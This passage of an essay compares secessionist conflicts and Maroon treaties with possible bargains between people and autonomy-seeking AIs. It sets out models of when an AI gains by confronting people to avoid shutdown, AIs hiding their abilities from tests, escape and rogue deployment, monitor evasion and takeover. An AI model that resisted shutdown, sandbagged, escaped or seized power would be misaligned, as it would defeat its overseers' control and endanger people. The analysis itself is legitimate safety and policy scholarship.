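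Florea attributes a breakaway territory's survival partly to military help from an outside patron, partly to the institutions separatists build, and partly to the number of people in the parent government who can veto a settlement. A conflict can stay unresolved for decades because enough of the people who could end it benefit from it. Mylonas puts more weight on the international system, arguing that the number of great powers and their rivalries determine where de facto states can appear and last. The two accounts overlap because a territory's patron is often a great power or depends on one.

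Nagorno-Karabakh, a mountainous part of Azerbaijan with an Armenian majority, lost its protection and then ceased to exist. By 1994 Armenian forces had won control of most of it, along with seven surrounding districts, and for a quarter of a century it had its own president, parliament and army. Meanwhile, Azerbaijan grew rich on oil and bought modern weapons. In a six-week war in 2020 it recaptured part of Karabakh and some of the surrounding districts. Russia then arranged a ceasefire under which the Armenians handed over the remaining districts and about 2,000 Russian peacekeepers moved in. After Russia invaded Ukraine, it had little attention to spare. Azerbaijan cut the only road to Armenia in December 2022 and attacked in September 2023. The peacekeepers did not resist, Armenia did not send its army, and Karabakh's leaders surrendered in about a day. More than 100,000 people, almost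 the entire population, fled to Armenia.

A deal made while the Armenians were ahead might not have protected Karabakh. Mediators had suggested for years that they return the surrounding districts in exchange for security guarantees and a later decision on status. But those districts were Karabakh's buffer, and handing them over would have made an attack easier, much as the Finns feared about their islands in 1939. Nobody could guarantee what Azerbaijan would do afterwards. *Recognition, Status Quo or Reintegration* (Caspersen 2018) found before the collapse that even ordinary contact with Karabakh and three similar territories ran into the parent state's insistence on its territorial integrity. The two sides could sometimes leave the question of status vague, but in Karabakh that lasted only while Azerbaijan lacked the means to end it.

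In Chechnya, a deal that left the territory's status undecided failed much faster. Chechen fighters recaptured their capital in August 1996, and an exhausted Russia agreed to a truce under which it would withdraw and any decision on Chechnya's status would wait until the end of 2001. Yeltsin offered a power-sharing arrangement in 1997 if Chechnya would rejoin Russia, Sambanis and colleagues note, but the Chechens had just won a war and turned it down. Their elected president, Aslan Maskhadov, led a ruined, unrecognised country and had little control over the commanders who had fought the war. In August 1999 two of those commanders led a raid into neighbouring Dagestan. The next month, bombs in Russian apartment buildings killed about 300 people. The Russian government blamed Chechens, though who planted the bombs is still disputed, and sent troops back into Chechnya.

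Maskhadov's trouble resembles that of Adu, the Saamaka chief who could not stop Zam-Zam from wrecking the peace of 1749. The Chechen truce put off the question of independence until a set date but specified almost nothing else. Postponement alone does not explain its failure, because postponement worked on Bougainville, an island region of Papua New Guinea that had also fought a long war. The 2001 peace agreement there put off the question for between ten and fifteen years, but it provided for a referendum and tied the timetable to the disposal of weapons under the watch of foreign monitors.

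Bougainville held its vote in 2019, and 98 per cent chose independence. According to the University of Tartu's *Overview of 2025* (2026), Papua New Guinea's parliament had still not ratified the result by the end of 2025, while Bougainville's leaders were aiming for statehood on 1 September 2027. The hardest part of the bargain is therefore still unsettled, but nobody has gone back to war over it.

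### Friends abroad

A de facto state needs recognition from other governments to become an ordinary one. Bridget Coggins, who studied secessionist movements from 1931 to 2000, argues that the great powers largely decide who gets it. Firm control of a territory is often not enough. Each power considers its own security and whether it has secessionists at home, and tries to act together with the others, since recognition by one government alone is worth little. The Confederacy had an army, a currency and a government in Richmond, and sent envoys to London and Paris for years, but neither Britain nor France recognised it.

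Secessionist movements adapt to what they think outsiders will reward. In *Secession and the Sovereignty Game* (2021), Griffiths describes them as trying to make holding on a burden for the parent state and to persuade others that their cause deserves support. Their methods depend on their setting. Catalan parties contest elections in a democracy, while Northern Cyprus already has its own territory and mostly has to hold it and wait. A group that copied another's tactics without sharing its circumstances would probably fail.

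Somaliland waited 34 years for recognition. It declared independence in 1991, when Somalia's government collapsed, and has since had its own currency, army and competitive elections. The border it claims is that of a former British protectorate, which became independent in 1960 and joined the former Italian colony to its south five days later. By Griffiths's reasoning, having a colonial border should have helped Somaliland's case, but Somalia never consented, and other African governments did not want to encourage their own separatists.

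Israel recognised Somaliland on 26 December 2025, the first member of the United Nations to do so. The two have since exchanged ambassadors, according to *Anticipation Deficit* (Idaan, 2026), an openly partisan account of Somalia's diplomatic losses. After Israel's elections in 2026, Somaliland's leaders worried that a new government might change course, and Israel reportedly promised that it would not (The Jerusalem Post, *Israel promises Somaliland recognition will remain unchanged under new gov't*). No other UN member appears to have followed. In October 2026, The Rio Times' *Somaliland Explained 2026* still described Somaliland as seeking recognition, with much depending on Washington. The United States, Britain, Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates deal with it unofficially.

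Two decades of competitive elections had not won Somaliland this recognition. Its location helped more, because its port at Berbera is near the entrance to the Red Sea, where Israel and several larger powers want partners. *Somaliland* (2026), by the Somaliland outlet Saxafi Media, makes the territory's case to American policymakers largely on the basis of that location.

Somaliland also had no protector like Karabakh's for most of its existence. It survived mainly because Somalia had no army capable of taking it back, so it could be in danger if Somalia grows stronger. Somaliland has also faced the problem Lincoln raised, that people within a seceding territory may want to secede from it in turn. In 2023, clan militias in the east, who prefer to belong to Somalia, drove its army away from the town of Las Anod.

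Recognition by other governments does not make up for a lack of control over the territory. Dozens of governments have at some time recognised the Sahrawi Republic, which claims Western Sahara and belongs to the African Union. But Morocco controls most of the territory, and the republic administers refugee camps in Algeria and a strip of desert, according to the University of Tartu. In October 2025 the UN Security Council called Morocco's autonomy plan a serious and credible basis for talks. Somaliland has very little recognition but controls most of the land it claims, and its people have been much better off than the Sahrawis.

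### Peace after the split

A government that lets a territory go may still end up fighting it later. Jaroslav Tir studied relations between the states that emerged when countries broke apart in the twentieth century. They tended to stay at peace if they had separated peacefully, and were more likely to fight again if they had separated by war. Disputes over land where one side's ethnic kin lived were the most dangerous. Sweden and Norway separated peacefully in 1905 and have not fought since. Eritrea became independent in 1993 after thirty years of war with Ethiopia. The new Ethiopian government had agreed to the separation, but by 1998 the two countries were fighting over a poor stretch of border around the town of Badme, in a war that killed tens of thousands of soldiers.

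Countries that separate without a war usually have less to quarrel about in the first place, so the pattern is not quite evidence that a peaceful separation causes a lasting peace. Tir's result is more useful for predicting whether peace will last after a separation than for judging what would have happened if Ethiopia had let Eritrea go in 1961.

Ethiopia made a different kind of mistake that decade when it ended Eritrea's autonomy. Eritrea had joined Ethiopia in a federation in 1952, with its own parliament and flag. The emperor, Haile Selassie, removed these protections one after another and abolished the federation in 1962. An insurgency that a handful of men had started the year before eventually grew into an army that helped bring down an Ethiopian government.

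David Siroky and John Cuffe, in *Lost Autonomy, Nationalism and Separatism* (2015), argue that losing autonomy is a common route to secession. They compared more than 300 groups between 1960 and 2000 and found that those that had recently lost autonomy were the most likely to turn to separatism. Groups that still have autonomy have leaders, offices and a budget they could use to organise a breakaway, but less reason to try, while groups that never had it may have plenty of reasons but no organisation. Groups that have just lost it often have both, because their former officials are still around and angry. They also have no reason to believe the government's next promise. Jamaica's Trelawny Town fits this description, since it went to war after white superintendents had taken over most of its captains' authority.

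Studies of civil war usually compare countries at war with all the others, and so put a region full of peaceful protesters in the same category as one where nobody is complaining. Germann and Sambanis instead ask first which groups begin to make peaceful claims, and then which claims become wars. They link lost autonomy to the appearance of claims. Exclusion from the central government matters more at the second step, when a claim turns violent. The violent movements in the dataset of Sambanis and colleagues took more than six years on average to turn violent, so governments generally had time to respond.

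Bormann and Savun's figures are consistent with the point about exclusion. Groups with no place in the central government had about three times the odds of starting a territorial war. But groups with current regional autonomy also had roughly twice the odds of those without it, after allowing for exclusion, wealth and past wars. Siroky and Cuffe would not expect that, since autonomous groups are supposed to have less to fight for.

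One explanation is that autonomy gives separatists the means to rebel. Another is that governments grant it mostly to groups they already have reason to fear, which might have rebelled even more without it. These explanations are hard to separate statistically, so granting autonomy for the first time is a gamble. There is stronger evidence against revoking autonomy once it has been granted.

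## Could people and autonomy-seeking AIs reach a lasting bargain?

When Haile Selassie abolished Eritrea's federation with Ethiopia, the Eritreans had no way to hold him to its terms. An AI would be in a similar position if its developers had promised to leave it running, and so would people relying on a promise from an AI that had since become much stronger than them. Both would be examples of Fearon's commitment problem.

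Coexistence does not require a perfectly aligned AI. Carlsmith warns of the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and people who shared power with AIs whose goals they disliked would not have suffered that. But something would have to keep that division of power stable. Bengio and colleagues worry that people and a much more capable AI would lack the balance of power that restrains human groups. Most proposals for coexistence therefore try to change what each side could gain by fighting.

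### When would an AI gain by fighting?

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) reduces the problem to a single choice between complying with people and confronting them. The AI receives a reward of 1 in every time step it is running. If it complies, there is a fixed probability in each step that people will shut it down for good. If it confronts them, it takes a one-time penalty, goes without its reward for that step, and then runs forever. The AI also discounts future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 in the next step counts for 0.99 now, a reward of 1 in the step after that counts for 0.99 × 0.99, and so on.

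If the risk of shutdown is 0.01 per step, each step of compliance is worth 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 times the step before, and all the steps together are worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9801), or about 50.25. Confrontation is worth 0.99 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 99, minus whatever the AI loses in the fight. The AI therefore gains by fighting if it loses less than 48.75 steps' reward.

If people reduce the risk to 0.001, compliance is worth about 91, and the AI gains by fighting only if the cost is below about 8. At zero risk, the AI would lose by fighting even at zero cost, because it would give up one step's reward and get nothing in return. The first and last rows of the table are Saklakov's examples, and the other rows apply the same formulas.

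| Discount factor | Shutdown risk per step | Value of complying | Value of fighting, before its cost | Fighting pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 90.99 | 99 | 8.01 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 100 | 99 | Never pays |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 500.25 | 999 | 498.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |

A low risk of shutdown is less reassuring to a very patient AI. With a discount factor of 0.999, an AI facing a shutdown risk of only 0.001 would give up almost 499 steps' reward to eliminate that risk, because it cares about a much longer future in which it might be shut down.

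Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing, and that fighting has no other downside. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a shutdown risk of 0.01, the AI would prefer to fight if its chance of success were above 51 per cent (50.25 ÷ 99). With a shutdown risk of 0.001, that threshold would rise to 92 per cent. So a fairly safe peace could satisfy an AI with a middling chance of winning, but not an AI that was almost certain to win.

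Saklakov adds people as a second player, who can see this too. If they know that the AI would gain or break even by fighting, they do better to shut it down first, so trust is not stable. If they know that it would lose, both sides can safely leave each other alone. People could still attack an AI that posed no threat if they suspected that it did.

Saklakov concludes that almost any misaligned AI would have reason to confront people, but the model doesn't support such a general claim. The argument for "almost any" relies on a theorem by Turner and colleagues that Thorstad criticised. One of Saklakov's own examples is a short-sighted AI that faces a 50 per cent risk of shutdown at every step and would still be worse off confronting people, even if there were no penalty for doing so. The model also treats disabling an off-switch, evading oversight and seizing control by force as the same action,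 so it cannot distinguish an AI that escapes from one that takes over.

### Leaving the Earth

Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, adds escape as a separate option. Machines don't need air or a mild climate, so an AI might build its own industry somewhere people have little use for. He uses Mars as an example because it has carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and many useful metals. The project would take decades or perhaps a century. For much of that time the AI would depend on Earth for precision parts and specialised tools, so a war would cut off its supplies.

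In Saklakov's terms, the AI has a lot to lose by fighting at the start because it needs Earth's factories. Its risk of being shut down then falls as it moves its computers and power supply out of people's reach. By the time it could fight without losing much, it would have little to fear from people and so less reason to fight.

This is the closest thing in the AI literature to marronage. It suits an AI that only wants to be left alone, but works less well for one that can always use more resources. Saklakov's model gives the AI the same reward per step whether it wins a war or never fights one. If seizing the Earth raised that reward from 1 to 1.1, then even for an AI at no risk of shutdown, peace would be worth 100 and fighting would be worth 108.9 before subtracting the losses from war. The AI would attack if those losses were below 8.9.

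People would also have to let the AI leave. It would become harder to stop every year, and they would have no way to check what it planned to do after leaving, so they would have a strong reason to stop it while they still could. Potapov concedes that people may be unable to commit to continued cooperation, and that the AI may be unable to show that it won't exploit a chance to take over. He hopes that the prospect of a peaceful exit would make both sides expect cooperation in the early years, when oversight is still possible. That is plausible, but he doesn't support it with a formal model, and a government nervous about a launch might not find it very reassuring.

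### Why a promise not to shut AIs down is weak

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think that promising not to shut an AI down would probably fail, even if fear of shutdown is its reason to fight. Their paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), starts from present law, under which an AI is its developer's property. If an AI's goals overlap with its company's by 40 per cent, the company has a strong reason to replace it with one at 80 per cent, and the AI has an equally strong reason to prevent this.

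They set this out as a game. For people, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. For the AI, it means permanently disempowering people. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. People face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a more forgiving game, and say they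 chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Suppose the law forbids people to delete or reprogram AIs but lets them keep using AIs for human purposes. People can then exploit an obedient AI but not destroy it, so the payoffs in the lower left cell change from 0 / 5,000 to 1,500 / 3,500. The AI now does better by obeying, which gives it 1,500, than by attacking, which gives it 1,000. People still prefer exploiting it, at 3,500, to leaving it alone, at 3,000. The result is peaceful, but if people stopped exploiting the AI, its best move would be to attack them, which would give it 5,000.

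A small change in the numbers also destroys this peace. If a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the AI still needs more than 1,000 to obey, which leaves people with less than 2,999. People would do better leaving the AI alone, and it would then attack, so no version of the promise works.

The larger problem is that the AI might not believe the promise. Protection would give the AI only what people could otherwise have extracted from it, so people would always be tempted to weaken the protection, and a later government could repeal it. If people expected AIs to grow stronger, they would also have a reason to attack early. In Saklakov's model, lowering the risk of shutdown from 0.01 to 0.001 makes fighting much less attractive, but this depends on the risk the AI expects, regardless of the law.

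### Could trade make peace pay?

Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them. An AI might, for instance, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. Today the customer could refuse to provide the computing time, or the AI's owner could confiscate it.

A contract in which people and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because no court would survive to punish the winner. But a court can enforce thousands of sales of computing time. In one paper's example, each side receives a payoff of 3 from every exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack, so both lose by fighting as long as they expect the trade to continue. Unlike a promise of protection, the arrangement doesn't require people to give up anything they would later want back.

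Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic in saying that discounting, which they leave out of this calculation, would generally just mean more exchanges. With a discount factor of 0.99 per exchange, an endless series of exchanges worth 3 each is worth only 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300 today, so adding exchanges can never bring the total to 5,000. To exceed 5,000, each exchange would have to be worth more than 50, or the discount factor would have to be above 0.9994. The payoffs are only illustrative, so this does not refute the proposal, but it does mean that trade restrains an AI only if the AI is patient or the trade is very valuable. Patience is also what made shutdown so threatening in Saklakov's model.

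Even with Salib and Goldstein's payoffs, mutual attack is a stable outcome as well as peace, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. They think legal rights would help by showing the AI that people meant to cooperate.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Hindus and Muslims clash less today in Indian cities where they have a long history of trading. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These groups had something to offer each other, but it is less obvious that people would have anything to offer a very capable AI.

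Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to eventually become better than people at every useful job, but think AIs might keep hiring people. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she gains by paying a slower accountant $300 to do it. An AI that wanted above all to discover prime numbers might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, so that it could spend all its computing power on primes.

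A bargain can work if the AI is short of something people don't need, such as specialised chips. If it is short of energy, keeping people alive uses energy it wants, and it would do better without them. The two shortages may be hard to separate. Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that the economics writer Noah Smith, whose argument Salib and Goldstein use, makes an exception for a world in which AIs can turn energy into more computing.

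The authors would not give AIs every right people have. They advise against letting AIs improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or keep their activities private, since each could quickly change the balance of power or hide such a change from people. They also accept that rights would not restrain an AI that could win a war with almost no loss to itself.

### Would free AIs obey the law?

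Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, makes a similar proposal but focuses more on honesty. He expects the first misaligned agents to be too weak to take over the world. Their developers could alter them or shut them down at any time, so they would have good reason to hide their goals and try to escape. If the law let them own property and pursue their goals openly, most of them would have less to hide. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible could buy or make them, which would be safer for it than stealing them and risking deactivation. Barnett would also keep some technical controls on AIs.

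A commenter on the essay compares this to giving burglars our money so they won't have to sneak in at night. Whatever the law allows, an AI that would benefit from breaking it will look for a way to do so. An AI that can own property can make more paperclips than one that can't, and one that can also start a pandemic might make even more. Suppose a pandemic would double an AI's expected wealth, even allowing for a 40 per cent chance of getting caught. People could avoid this by paying the AI not to start one. Both sides would prefer that to the pandemic, but it is extortion, and the AI could demand more five minutes later.

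Barnett replies that people also have conflicting goals but mostly live in peace, because institutions make cheating unprofitable. The commenter thinks this overlooks how many people follow norms without calculating whether they benefit. If 1 per cent of people are ruthless, a society can rely on the others to staff its courts and police. If nearly every judge and police officer were ruthless too, the same laws might not protect anyone. The commenter has the stronger argument, since Barnett's legal system needs someone to run it. But Barnett only needs crime to be unprofitable for most AIs, which seems achievable while people still control the power stations and data centres.

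Barnett argues that, in the longer term, AIs would have less reason to harm people as people mattered less. Few of us need to fight hunter-gatherers to get what we want, because they control very little that we need. He also doubts that people would end up worse off than if AIs had never existed, even if AIs extorted them, because AIs would create so much new wealth. People might have to settle for a comfortable retirement. He admits that he has not fully defended this claim.

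### Hidden strength and rising power

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) is more pessimistic than in his work with Salib. He applies Fearon's bargaining model to people and AIs of roughly human ability, and argues that the common causes of war would be unusually strong between them.

Private information is one of these causes. People struggle to measure what an AI can do or to understand how it works inside, and neither side would have past wars of this kind to learn from. The two sides might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

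Better tests would help only if AIs tried their best on them. Mohseni considers a case in which people would halt any AI that they knew to be highly capable. If such AIs are fairly rare and give up little by hiding their ability, all of them hide it, including the aligned ones, because they too would rather keep running. People then learn nothing from the test about which AIs are highly capable, and catching an AI hiding its ability does not show that it is misaligned. Mohseni therefore advises against any rule that halts AIs for their capabilities alone.

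Commitment is the other difficulty, because changes in the balance of power make promises unreliable. More data and computing power tend to make AIs more capable, sometimes in sudden jumps, and AIs may also learn to improve themselves. A bargain that reflected this year's balance of power could be badly out of date by next year. Goldstein suggests capping increases in AI capabilities to slow this change. But a cap would require people to give up much of what they hoped to gain from AI, and competing companies and governments would each have a reason to exceed it.

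Goldstein adds that people and AIs would struggle to limit a war once it began. Human enemies have sometimes agreed to spare cities and civilians or to stay behind a border, partly because both sides had cities, civilians and borders to protect. An AI might have none of these. He suggests giving AIs physical territory of their own, or letting them take part in democratic government. Salib and Goldstein are more cautious about political rights and make no strong prediction about their effect.

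A commitment that bound the AI in advance would, at least in principle, solve the problem of rising power. In Mohseni's model, people can stop the move to more capable AI if they expect a worse deal afterwards. Stopping can leave both sides worse off than they would have been under a deal they would have accepted. If the AI could commit itself to a future division, people would never have to stop an arrangement that was good for both. But the commitment would have to hold even though the AI might later outwit whoever enforced it. People would also have to negotiate it while they could still stop the move, because the AI would have a stronger bargaining position afterwards.

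### A peaceful bargain can leave people worse off

A settlement has to leave both sides better off than fighting would, but it can still leave people worse off than they were before AI. Mohseni distinguishes these two standards, which most writers on coexistence treat as one.

In his model, people and AIs divide all resources between them. Before AI, people held all the resources. If AI doubles the productivity of whatever people hold, they need half of all resources to be as well off as before. If AI raises that productivity tenfold, they need only a tenth.

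An AI that does not care about people and can do everything without them gains nothing from the resources it leaves them. If it leaves them half, it can produce only half of what it could with everything. It will therefore leave people enough to keep their old standard of living only if conflict would destroy more than half of its potential output.

People would need less power to do damage if the AI still needed their work. Suppose it would lose 30 per cent of its output without that work, and conflict would destroy another 25 per cent of its potential. The total loss would be 55 per cent, so the AI could accept a deal that left people half. But an AI with enough bargaining power could still hold out for a deal that was worse for people.

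Suppose instead that the AI is fully independent, and that in a conflict it would lose 20 per cent of its potential output and people would lose 80 per cent of the wellbeing they had before AI. The AI would then accept any agreement that gives people up to 20 per cent of resources. By Mohseni's formula for human wellbeing, with productivity doubled, people would be better off accepting anything above about 7 per cent than fighting. The two sides could therefore agree on any share between about 7 and 20 per cent, but every share in that range leaves people far short of the half they need. At 15 per cent, people would have about two-fifths of their former wellbeing without any conflict having occurred, and neither side would have a reason to start one.

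The damage people can do may also matter less over time. Destroying 50 units of output would be a disaster for an AI that could produce 80, but only a 5 per cent loss for one that could produce 1,000. Facing the more productive AI, people would keep their old standard of living only if AI had also made their own resources more than 20 times as productive.

Comparative advantage does not guarantee people a good bargain, because it shows only that they add something to what AIs can produce. An uncaring AI will pay no more than that contribution is worth, which may be less than people need. Competition between AIs could push the payment up to the contribution's full value, but no further. If many groups of people can supply the same thing, they will undercut one another. A small group that controls something AIs cannot get elsewhere, such as the supply of chips, could do very well while most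 people did badly.

Mohseni agrees with part of Barnett's argument about hunter-gatherers. An AI that could get everything it wanted without touching what people have would leave them as well off as before, with or without a bargain. But an AI can make people poorer without attacking them if it outbids them for land, energy and materials, and even an autonomy-seeking AI might buy up the farmland.

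Much therefore depends on whether the AI's wants have a limit. If they do, providing for people can come to require the AI to give up little that it wants, and an AI that cared about them only a little might keep them comfortable. Mohseni finds that if more resources are always much more useful to the AI than to people, the AI must be almost perfectly aligned before it will leave them enough. He assumes that the AI's wants are unlimited but accepts that this could be false. Instrumental convergence gives the assumption some support, but developers might be able to build AIs whose goals are not open-ended.

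AIs that care about people might still lose out to AIs that don't. Suppose caring AIs leave people 10 per cent of their resources, uncaring ones leave nothing, and both kinds multiply in proportion to what they keep. If monitors catch half of the uncaring AIs and confiscate 15 per cent of what those hold, uncaring AIs lose 7.5 per cent on average. That is less than the 10 per cent caring AIs give up, so the uncaring AIs spread. Using AIs as the monitors makes this worse, because as uncaring AIs multiply, more of the monitors will be uncaring too.

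### Making deals with today's AIs

If human bargaining power is going to shrink, people should bargain early. Two posts on the forum LessWrong that link to Barnett's essay take up this idea. *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) concerns AIs that hide their real aims, and *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) recommends giving AIs what they want when it is easy to provide. For example, a developer might offer an AI some computing time if it admits that its goals differ from the intended ones. The developer would learn something valuable while giving up little, and the AI would get more than it could expect from an escape attempt that would probably fail.

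*How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a similar arrangement inside companies run by AIs. The AI in charge could employ other AIs that it suspected of having very different goals, as long as it gave them narrow permissions and paid them for useful work. The employed AIs would have no legal identity and so could not hold money, so it would pay them by letting them use a small share of the company's resources.

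A developer could offer the same terms now, but the AI couldn't enforce them, and the developer would still own both the AI and its wages. Someone independent would have to hold the payment, with the power to hand it over even if the developer objected.

It may also be unclear who has agreed to the deal. *How to Count AIs* points out that copies of the same model with different initial prompts might have very different goals. A developer could pay one copy for its honesty, but the next copy might not consider itself bound by the agreement.

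## Do the conditions of past settlements hold for AIs?

A developer that makes a deal with one copy of an AI cannot be sure how many other copies will honour it. Jamaica's governor had less reason to doubt that the Maroons would honour their deal, because Cudjoe led only a few hundred people and hanged two who had joined a revolt. Other features of the Maroons' situation also helped them win and keep peace. The table gives a rough judgement of how each would change if an AI were seeking autonomy.

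| Condition | In the colonies | For AIs |
|---|---|---|
| A refuge that is costly to search | Mountains, swamps and rapids | Weaker now, later unknown |
| Growth slow enough to cap | Births only, once recruitment stopped | Much weaker |
| Dependence on trade | Guns, tools and cloth | Stronger now, but could end |
| Inspection by residents | White officials in the towns | Closer access, harder question |
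| Willingness to police other escapers | Paid hunts for runaways | Unknown |
| Few further claimants | A handful of communities | Weaker |
| Outside patrons | Seldom reliable | Unknown |

### Hiding on other people's machines

An AI needs computers, which have owners, use electricity and sit in buildings that can be found. Potapov's factories on Mars would be remote, but an AI that escaped on Earth would have to run on someone else's machines. Its position would be more like that of the couple who hid for more than a year under a trapdoor beside a Georgia road than that of the Maroons in the Cockpit Country.

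Searching can be hard even for a company looking through its own files. Anthropic wanted to know how often its Claude models had reached the open internet by mistake during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. It found three incidents and missed a fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used a filter to pick out 9.2 million, and had Claude review those. The wider search found nothing else as serious. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the missed incident happened in January and came to light only in August.

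Nobody died in this search, and software did most of the work. If pursuit stayed this easy, an AI would have less bargaining power than the Maroons had. But a search would be much slower if the machines belonged to thousands of owners who didn't want them searched.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, studied how likely such hiding was among agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concerns rogue deployments, meaning AIs that run without their developer's permission. According to a machine-made summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), the main finding was that these agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but not robust ones. Models have improved a great deal since March, so the finding may be out of date.

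### Growth that no treaty has had to cap

The population of the eastern Maroon towns grew by about 1.1 per cent a year under the peace. At that rate, a community of 300 would have about 317 members after five years. If 300 copies of an AI doubled in number every six months, there would be 307,200 after five years. The six-month figure is invented, and a shortage of hardware might well slow the copying. But Article 9 of Cudjoe's treaty worked because births are slow, and nothing comparable slows the copying of software.

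A treaty could cap hardware instead, as Jamaica's treaty capped land. Computers are fairly easy to count, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate theirs. But better software gets more out of the same machines. If it doubled their useful output every year, a fixed allotment would do 32 times as much work after five years. Trelawny Town's 1,500 acres had no comparable growth in productivity, and the town eventually outgrew them.

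The abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure as they grow, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A cap that depends on noticing when an AI crosses such a threshold would be hard to enforce if the inspectors and the company could not agree whether it had.

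In Jamaica, the colony wanted the Maroon population to stay small. AI developers, by contrast, make money from better models and use current models to build the next ones, so they are driving the growth that a treaty would have to limit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to pace its development. Any such agreement would first have to hold between human competitors, which is Goldstein's worry about caps.

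### Chips and electricity

Hardly any Maroon community depended on the people it had left as completely as an escaped AI would. Maroons who lost their trade with the coast went short of gunpowder and cloth, but an AI that lost its electricity would stop running. It would also need new chips as its old ones wore out. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply.

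This dependence should make peace attractive to an AI, because a war that wrecked the power grid or the chip factories would also wreck the AI. But it also makes the AI easy to shut down, which in Saklakov's model gives it a reason to fear people. A settlement therefore requires that people can cut off supplies and that the AI believes they won't while it keeps its side of the bargain. The presents Suriname sent after 1762 worked this way, though the Ndyuka and the Saamaka could still grow their own food if a shipment failed.

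Embargoes are also hard to enforce. Some lumber companies bought shingles from the maroons of the Great Dismal Swamp without asking where they came from, and an AI with something valuable to sell might find similar customers. The larger uncertainty is how long the AI would depend on people. It would need them much less once robots could run power stations and chip factories. If both sides expected this, people would have a reason to act before it happened, so dependence that is certain to end may give less security than its present strength suggests.

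### Would AIs police other AIs?

In a sense, Claude already polices Claude. When Anthropic tested a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8 against the security incidents, the monitor flagged about half of one model's actions during an attack, but only around 1 per cent of the actions of another model, Claude Mythos 5, whose written reasoning repeatedly described everything around it as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of Mythos 5's actions.

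The monitor seems to have been too trusting rather than disloyal. That is somewhat encouraging, because a company can more easily correct a monitor that is too trusting than one that conspires. But the monitor had no autonomy and no bargain of its own to protect. Jamaica's Maroons hunted runaways slowly, for pay, after a treaty had given them interests separate from those of people still enslaved. It isn't clear whether two copies of one model would come to see their interests as separate too. If they did not, a promise to catch other escapers could be worth very little, and Mohseni's argument that uncaring AIs make poor monitors would apply.

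Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its incidents, but each involved a single copy working alone, so there was nobody to coordinate with.

### The queue behind the first claimant

By Walter's reasoning, a government is most tempted to fight the first group that asks to leave when many others may follow. AI developers keep increasing the number of AIs that could ask. Anthropic's assessment compares eleven Claude models, starting with the Claude 4 series from 2025, and each can run as many copies at the same time. Rival companies have their own models. A developer might be able to afford a promise to keep one AI running, but making the same promise to every later model would soon become expensive.

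Griffiths's explanation of the Soviet breakup suggests a way to limit the precedent. Moscow used an existing distinction, releasing the union republics and keeping the autonomous ones. A developer might likewise make its offer only to models it had retired from service, or only to a fixed number a year. The limit could be arbitrary as long as later models could see what it was.

Planters failed to keep news of revolts from enslaved people within earshot. Later AI models might likewise know a lot about how people had treated earlier ones, because developers train them on large amounts of public text. A developer that broke a promise to one model could expect its successors to read about it, and would get some credit for a promise it kept. The developer could try to edit the account before training, but a successor that suspected this would have little reason to trust anything it had read.

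### Who would take the AI's side?

Colonists in Jamaica suspected Spanish Cuba of arming the Maroons, and British troops left a fort and its cannon to the people at Prospect Bluff. Karabakh lasted while Russia and Armenia protected it. An AI seeking autonomy might also find patrons, such as a government that wanted its help against a rival or people who thought it deserved freedom.

A patron state could provide machines and legal protection, but it would probably want services in return, so the AI might only be changing masters. The patron's involvement would also make the government the AI had escaped less willing to settle. Butt expects states to fight hardest when a rival is helping the separatists, and an AI under a hostile power's protection would look like that power's weapon. No AI has yet been in this position, so any forecast is a guess.

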